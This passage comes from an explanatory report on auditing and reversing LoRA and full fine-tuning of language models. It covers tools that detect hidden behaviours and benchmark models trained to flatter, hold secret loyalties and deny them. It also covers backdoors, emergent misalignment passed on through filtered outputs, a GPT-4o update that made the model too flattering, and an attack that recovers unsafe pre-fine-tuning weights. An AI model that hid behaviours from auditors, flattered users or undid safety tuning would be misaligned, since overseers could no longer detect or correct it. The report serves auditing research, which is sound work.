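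The researchers then trained a second adapter, which we can call the reader, to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They trained it while attached to 4,660 of the tuned models in turn, then tested it on the remaining 100. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the real topic.

| Method | Secret code as trigger | Invisible character as trigger |
|---|---|---|
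| Asking the tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Guessing from answers to 20 questions | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| Trained reader | 4.76 | 4.58 |

The reader was not trained on the invisible-character trigger, and it could identify the topic without being given the trigger. It also worked well on higher-rank adapters. On full fine-tunes, it worked well for Gemma3-4B and less well, but with some success, for Qwen3-4B. Because the reader was trained only on rank-1 adapters, the weaker result may be due to unfamiliarity rather than a basic problem with reading full fine-tunes.

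The main failure was that readers didn't transfer between kinds of task. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a reader to recover the headline behind a set of news stories. It did this well, but a reader trained for either task was essentially useless for the other. This matters because a real auditor doesn't know in advance whether to look for a hidden topic, a false fact or a harmful habit.

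A discussion of the work on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, mentions a similar attempt in which the researchers trained soft prompts to reproduce a tuned model's behaviour and then tried to interpret them. The prompts reproduced the behaviour closely but didn't resemble the change or its trigger, so even a very small set of trained parameters can be unreadable.

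### Harder tests

AuditBench is a set of 56 models built to be difficult to audit. Each was trained to show one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then to deny it when questioned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that a single reader of the kind Goel and colleagues developed, trained on six categories of behaviour, identified these hidden behaviours better than every other method in the benchmark.

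Even the best method often fails. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained readers on 520 tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and asked each AuditBench model 50 questions about itself. An ordinary reader soon memorised the 520 models, so they averaged the weights of pairs of models and trained the reader to describe both behaviours. This raised the share of answers that identified the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to 20%. In the hardest group, the share stayed at about 8%.

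*LoRAcles* trains a separate language model to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. To avoid labelling thousands of behaviours by hand, it trains adapters on small sets of documents and then trains the model to answer questions about those documents. Performance improved steadily as the number of adapters increased to 100,000. The model could describe some triggers that depend on meaning instead of a fixed word, and some behaviours learned through full fine-tuning. However, it tends to invent findings, and it usually detects only the most obvious change, which limits its use on models that have learned many things at once.

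The model card for *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, one of these tools, reports a peak score of 48.2% on AuditBench. Each AuditBench model counts as a success if any of six answers matches its behaviour, so between 8% and 48% of the individual answers could have been right. We therefore can't compare the 48.2% with the 20% share of individual answers that Boëlle and colleagues' results imply. According to the card, accepting loose paraphrases raises scores by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5.

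An earlier version of the same tool scored 0%. The model card attributes this to the way LoRA updates are scaled, which made the size of the direction vectors vary 32-fold between ranks. With more consistent scaling, the model learned to use the vectors. A tool can therefore fail on an adapter because of a numerical convention unrelated to the behaviour.

How developers instilled the behaviour also affects which tools can find it. Some AuditBench models learned from documents that describe the behaviour, and others from conversations that demonstrate it. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports strong results for models trained on documents but results near the baseline for those trained on conversations. Boëlle and colleagues' readers, by contrast, improved most on models trained on conversations, and the hardest group for them had learned from documents.

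Because of errors like these, a trained reader is most useful for suggesting what to test next. *W2T* (2026), which studies what adapter weights reveal about a model's abilities, similarly advises against treating the results of such tools as conclusive evidence of whether a model is safe.

### Does the tuning method itself make a difference?

Boëlle and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about rank. They trained adapters of different ranks on the same language tasks, such as translation and classification, and scored from 1 to 5 how well a reader described each task.

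| Ranks used to train the reader | Score on rank-1 adapters | Score on rank-16 adapters | Score on rank-64 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 4.24 | 4.17 | 4.19 |
| Rank 64 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 4.84 |

The readers described rank-1 and rank-64 adapters about equally well, even though a rank-64 adapter has 64 times as many directions. They also did better when trained on rank-64 adapters, even when the adapter under test had rank 1. Having fewer directions to inspect was therefore no advantage for this kind of tool. The task was fairly easy, though, because the descriptions of all the test tasks had appeared in the readers' training.

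That experiment didn't include full fine-tuning, and the comparisons that included it also varied other factors. Bulut's adapters and full fine-tunes had the same backdoor and passed the same test of behaviour, but they changed different matrices. The two "BadMagic" models differed in training recipe and backdoor strength. Goel and colleagues trained their reader on rank-1 adapters before applying it to a full fine-tune.

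None of these studies trained the same behaviour to the same strength in the same matrices, with and without a rank limit, and then had an auditor examine both models with tools suited to each. We therefore don't know whether Bulut's reviewer missed the adapters because of their low rank or their location. We also don't know whether a person inspecting 224 directions would identify a harmful change more often, or sooner, than one inspecting the full update.

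A low rank gives auditors fewer directions to inspect, but it could also change the behaviour they need to find. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, misalignment was highest at rank 1, the lowest possible rank.

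## Can a parameter-efficient change be undone?

Engineers can exactly undo either a parameter-efficient change or full fine-tuning if they still have the original weights. Adapters are more practical because they take less storage and load faster, and a server can switch them on or off for each request. Undoing a change does not reverse what the model did while the change was active.

### When the original weights are available

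| Situation | How to undo the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | Unload the adapter | Exact |
| Merged adapter, adapter file kept | Subtract the update | Nearly exact |
| Merged adapter or full fine-tune, original weights kept | Load the original weights | Exact |
| Merged adapter or full fine-tune, nothing kept | Estimate the original weights or train again | Usually inexact |

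Unloading a LoRA, bottleneck adapter, prefix or soft prompt restores the original model, because training doesn't change the original weights. The one complication is a conversation already in progress, where answers generated with the adapter remain in the model's context after an engineer unloads it. The server may also hold cached keys and values computed with the adapter. A clean rollback therefore requires clearing this cache and starting a new conversation.

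Restoring a saved copy of the original weights undoes full fine-tuning just as exactly, but it takes far more storage. At 16 bits per parameter, a copy of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, while a rank-16 adapter for it takes about 80 megabytes.

Adapters also make it harder to lose the original model by accident. A separate adapter can't run without the original weights, so anyone using one must have them. After full fine-tuning, the new model runs on its own, and someone has to remember to keep the old one. Losing the original matters less if anyone can download it again, provided the firm recorded exactly which version it started from.

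Both kinds of rollback undo either the whole change or none of it. If a hospital's adapter has learned useful medical vocabulary along with some dangerous advice, unloading it removes the vocabulary as well as the advice.

### Subtracting a merged adapter

Hu and colleagues pointed out that subtracting a merged LoRA update recovers the original matrix. This is true in exact arithmetic, but computers store weights with limited precision, so rounding may prevent exact recovery. Many models use bfloat16, the 16-bit format that hid small updates in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Neighbouring bfloat16 values between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart.

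Suppose a weight of 0.0005 receives an update of 0.25. The sum is 0.2505, which the computer rounds to 0.25. When an engineer later subtracts the update, the result is zero instead of the original 0.0005.

Subtracting a merged update leaves a large error relative to the original weight only when the update is much larger than the weight, and most updates are smaller than the weights they change. For example, a bfloat16 weight of 0.3008 that receives an update of 0.01 becomes 0.3108, which rounds to 0.3105. Subtracting 0.01 gives 0.3005, which rounds back to the original 0.3008. The rounding error disappears because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values is the same before and after the merge. Most weights therefore return exactly, and the rest are usually off by very little. An engineer who needs an exact rollback should still reload the original weights.

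Merging IA3 multiplies each row of a matrix by a trained number, so undoing the merge means dividing by that number. If the number is zero, the merged row contains only zeros, and division cannot recover the original values.

### When nobody kept a copy

Undoing the change exactly requires either the original weights or the adapter file, because the tuned weights alone don't show what the update was. A weight that is now 0.7 could have been 0.5 with an update of 0.2, or 0.9 with an update of −0.2.

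Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that this makes changes to shared weights "structurally irreversible", while changes stored in a removable adapter are reversible by design. To measure the difference, Konduru proposes a recoverability score:

recoverability = 1 − KL(starting ‖ rolled back) / KL(starting ‖ tuned)

Suppose tuning produces a KL divergence of 0.40 nats from the starting model, and a rollback reduces it to 0.10. The score is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75, so the rollback has removed three-quarters of the divergence. A perfect rollback scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.

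Konduru states that the score always lies between 0 and 1, but it can be negative. If an attempted rollback raises the divergence from 0.40 to 0.60, the score is −0.5. The score is also unreliable when tuning has barely changed the outputs, because its denominator is then close to zero.

Because the score is based on an average, it can be high even when a rare behaviour remains. If a rollback from 0.40 nats left only the rare backdoor described earlier, which added 0.0005 nats to the average, the rollback would score 0.999. Konduru therefore also recommends checking the divergence on each prompt separately, though this helps only if the test prompts include the backdoor's trigger.

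In Konduru's experiments on Qwen2.5 models, removable adapters scored 1 and changes to the shared weights scored 0. The scores differed because Konduru kept the original weights for the adapter models but had no saved copy for the others. With a saved copy, full fine-tuning would also have scored 1. If Konduru had merged the adapters and deleted both the adapter files and the original weights, the adapter models would have been as hard to restore as the fully fine-tuned ones.

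The experiments also provide little evidence about how far ordinary full fine-tuning moves a model. The paper reports measured divergences only for what it calls direct weight mutation, which includes arbitrary changes to the weights. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, these ranged from 0.17 nats at the lowest intensity to 14.7 at the highest. The recoverability figures for mutated weights are inconsistent. One table gives 0, and another gives 30%, 40% and 10% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

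Several tuned models together can provide enough information to recover the original weights when a single one does not. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed this for merged LoRA models that share a starting model. Each model contains the same original matrix plus its own low-rank update. With enough models, they could separate the original matrix from the updates without training data or running the models. They recovered the original weights almost perfectly from five versions of an image classifier or of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the language model Mistral-7B, they used 8 or 12 versions, depending on the kind of tuning.

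A developer may want to prevent this kind of rollback. A company might withhold a raw pretrained model because it answers dangerous requests, and release several merged versions made safer with LoRA. An attacker who collected enough of these versions might be able to reconstruct the raw model. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family released this way, and of no defence against the attack. They expected full fine-tuning to be the hardest case to reverse, since it doesn't force the differences between models to be low-rank. A low-rank change can therefore be easier to reverse, even after merging.

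### Undoing a change by further training

Engineers who want to remove only part of a change, or who have lost the original model, can retrain the changed model on good examples. Two studies tried this on models with emergent misalignment.

*An Emergent Mirage* trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky answers again. Misalignment dropped sharply after about 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. At first, the safe training seemed to have both reversed the change and protected the model against its return.

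The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round of risky training did make the model misaligned again, so the apparent protection had come largely from the difference in length. How quickly the model recovered once the lengths matched is less clear. According to the abstract, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but a figure caption describes realignment soon after the correction.

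Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of tests in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They wrote harmful and harmless answers for twelve combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or sports summaries. They trained a LoRA adapter on 4,100 harmful answers from one combination, merged it into the model, and then trained a new adapter on harmless answers from one of the twelve. In most cases, misalignment on a broad set of questions fell almost to zero, even when the harmless answers concerned a different subject and task, such as sports summaries for a model trained to give bad medical advice.

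A second experiment trained the misaligned model to match the starting model's next-token probabilities, either on 240 varied prompts or on some of the harmful answers that had caused the misalignment.

| Model | Misaligned answers before | After matching the teacher on varied prompts | After matching the teacher on the harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
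| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The last column is surprising because the model recovered while training on the same kind of text that had made it harmful. It recovered because the training target had changed from reproducing the harmful words to matching the starting model's predictions for each next word. This fits the earlier evidence that the training target matters at least as much as limits on the update.

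The method has a practical limit, because anyone who can run the starting model as a teacher could use that model instead. Matching a teacher is more useful when the tuned model has also learned something worth keeping, but Askin and colleagues didn't test whether other learned skills survived.

Neither study shows that further training fully restored the original model. Both measured the share of misaligned answers, but a model can stop giving such answers and still differ from the original in other ways, as the reversed models in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* did. After realignment, the weights of Askin and colleagues' models still contained the harmful update, and a second update counteracted it. Misalignment returned in *An Emergent Mirage*, which is a reason to test whether further training will make a model that seems realigned misaligned again.

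Both studies used only LoRA, so they can't tell us whether LoRA changes are easier to train away than changes from full fine-tuning.

### Running many adapters on one model

Separate adapters are most useful when many customers share one model. The server keeps the starting model in memory and applies each customer's adapter to that customer's requests. If one adapter causes bad outputs, the provider can stop using it without interrupting anyone else. Merging an adapter removes this advantage because the adapter then affects every request to that copy of the model.

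The switching can be automatic. Han, Du and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, built a system that adjusts how much it uses its LoRA adapters for each input. It estimates how closely the input resembles the fine-tuning data and favours bypassing the adapters when the input is unfamiliar. In their tests, this preserved general abilities better than other parameter-efficient methods did. In effect, it partly undoes the fine-tuning for requests outside the adapters' subject. It wouldn't help with a harmful behaviour inside that subject, because the system is most likely to use the adapters for those requests.

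Many public adapters depend on a few families of base model. Taraghi and colleagues collected adapter files from Hugging Face, nearly all of them for LoRA, and found that the five most common families accounted for about 63% of the files. Qwen models alone accounted for about 27%.

Sharing a model also creates a dependency, because an adapter works properly only with the weights it was trained on. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, tested what happens when a provider updates the shared model. They trained an adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, then continued training the underlying model on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news articles in turn. After each stage, they attached the old adapter to the updated model and tested the pair on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The pair always scored lower than the original combination but higher than the updated model alone.

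The old adapter worked best after the fourth stage, even though the model had by then been updated for longest, so the damage didn't simply grow with the number of updates. The researchers suggest that news articles may resemble the original pretraining text more closely than the other material did. A provider therefore can't judge from the length of an update whether old adapters will still work.

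Replacing the adapters can take a lot of GPU time. Xu and colleagues estimate 8,000 hours to retrain 2,000 of them at four hours each. Their own method starts from the old adapter. It adds that adapter to a low-rank version of the change in the shared model, scaling each by a factor found through a search, and trains from the result. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the new adapter reached 91% accuracy in about 8 hours, compared with 71 hours for an adapter trained from scratch. But in these main experiments, the researchers updated the shared model with rank-64 LoRA because they lacked the resources to update every weight. A developer's real update might change the model much more and leave less of the old adapter worth reusing.

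Model updates also complicate rollback. Unloading an adapter returns a service to the current version of the shared model. If the provider has updated that model since the adapter was made, the customer may never have tested the new version. Restoring the old service exactly requires both the old adapter and the old shared model, so the provider has to keep every version that customers might need. A full fine-tune doesn't have this problem because it contains all its own weights, so updates to the original model don't affect it.

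### Checking which model an adapter belongs to

An adapter can also be paired with the wrong model. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) found an adapter on Hugging Face that was publicly listed as suitable for Llama-3.1, although its configuration file named the older Llama-3 as its base model. The two models have the same architecture, so the adapter loads without an error.

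The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten short prompts with and without each of six adapters. They measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions and how often the most likely token stayed the same.

| Adapter | KL divergence (nats) | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.42 | 60% |
| Medicine | 0.06 | 60% |
| Code | 0.04 | 80% |
| General language | 0.01 | 70% |
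| Second code adapter, almost no update | 0.00 | 100% |
| Made for Llama-3 | 0.10 | 80% |

The test correctly showed that one of the code adapters had almost no effect. It missed the adapter made for the wrong model, because that adapter's effect on the outputs was well within the range of the legitimate adapters' effects. Only a comparison of the declared starting model with the actual one revealed that error.

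The mistake had serious consequences when the researchers merged the adapters. With the updates from the four legitimate adapters, the model solved 61.5% of the GSM8K word problems, but adding the mismatched adapter reduced this to 38.1%. (The paper's text gives the loss as 22.2 points, but the scores in its table differ by 23.4.) A small KL divergence on a few short prompts can therefore accompany a large loss of ability elsewhere.

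Whether an engineer can remove a bad adapter after merging it with others depends on how they combined the updates. If they added the updates together, they can subtract the bad one, leaving only rounding errors. Some merging methods discard small changes and choose one direction when adapters would move a weight in opposite directions. Each adapter's contribution then depends on the others, so subtracting one doesn't give the result of merging the rest. The engineer would have to redo the merge without the bad adapter, starting from the original model and the individual adapter files.

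Aharon and colleagues also checked 80 adapters drawn at random from search results, 40 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Only six passed both checks, which required the right declared starting model and an update above a minimum size. Eighteen of the 80 failed to load, and 41 of the rest named a different starting model, on which they may work perfectly well. The low pass rate therefore describes the risk of picking an adapter from search results without reading its configuration file, not the share of adapters that are defective.

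The size check could also reject adapters that work. The minimum was 1.0, and the general-language adapter measured only 1.07. On its own, that adapter lowered the model's GSM8K score by 5.3 points, so an adapter just below the minimum could still have a noticeable effect.

Both checks would miss an adapter that contains a hidden harmful behaviour, and the first relies on the supplier to name the starting model truthfully. For merged models, the weights can provide some evidence of the starting model. Horwitz and colleagues note that two LoRA models with the same starting model differ by a low-rank matrix, while those with different starting models generally don't. They used this to pick out a model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4 among others derived from version 1.5.

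### What a rollback can't reverse

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and too ready to agree with users. The company said it had returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version. Such a rollback requires the developer to have kept the earlier version, but it doesn't require an adapter. The rollback couldn't change the advice people had already received or the decisions they had made because of it.

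Unloading an adapter doesn't undo actions the model has already taken. It doesn't restore a file the model deleted, recall an email it sent or reverse a payment it made. If the model has revealed a customer's medical records, the person who read them still knows what they say. Separate adapters do have an advantage, because they can be unloaded quickly, which limits how much more harm the model can do.

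A changed model can also pass its behaviour on to other models. Askin and colleagues misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had them answer ordinary questions. They used another model to filter out misaligned or incoherent answers, then trained fresh copies of Llama on the rest. The misaligned models gave harmful answers 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original Llama. The copies trained on the filtered answers did so 57.6% of the time. When the training answers were solutions to mathematics problems, the rate was still 25.6%.

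The copies started from the same model as the misaligned versions, so these results don't show that the behaviour would pass as easily to an unrelated model. But companies often train new models on the outputs of existing ones, and most of the effect remained after filtering in this experiment. Unloading the adapter from the first model would not change these later models, so someone would have to find each one and roll it back separately.
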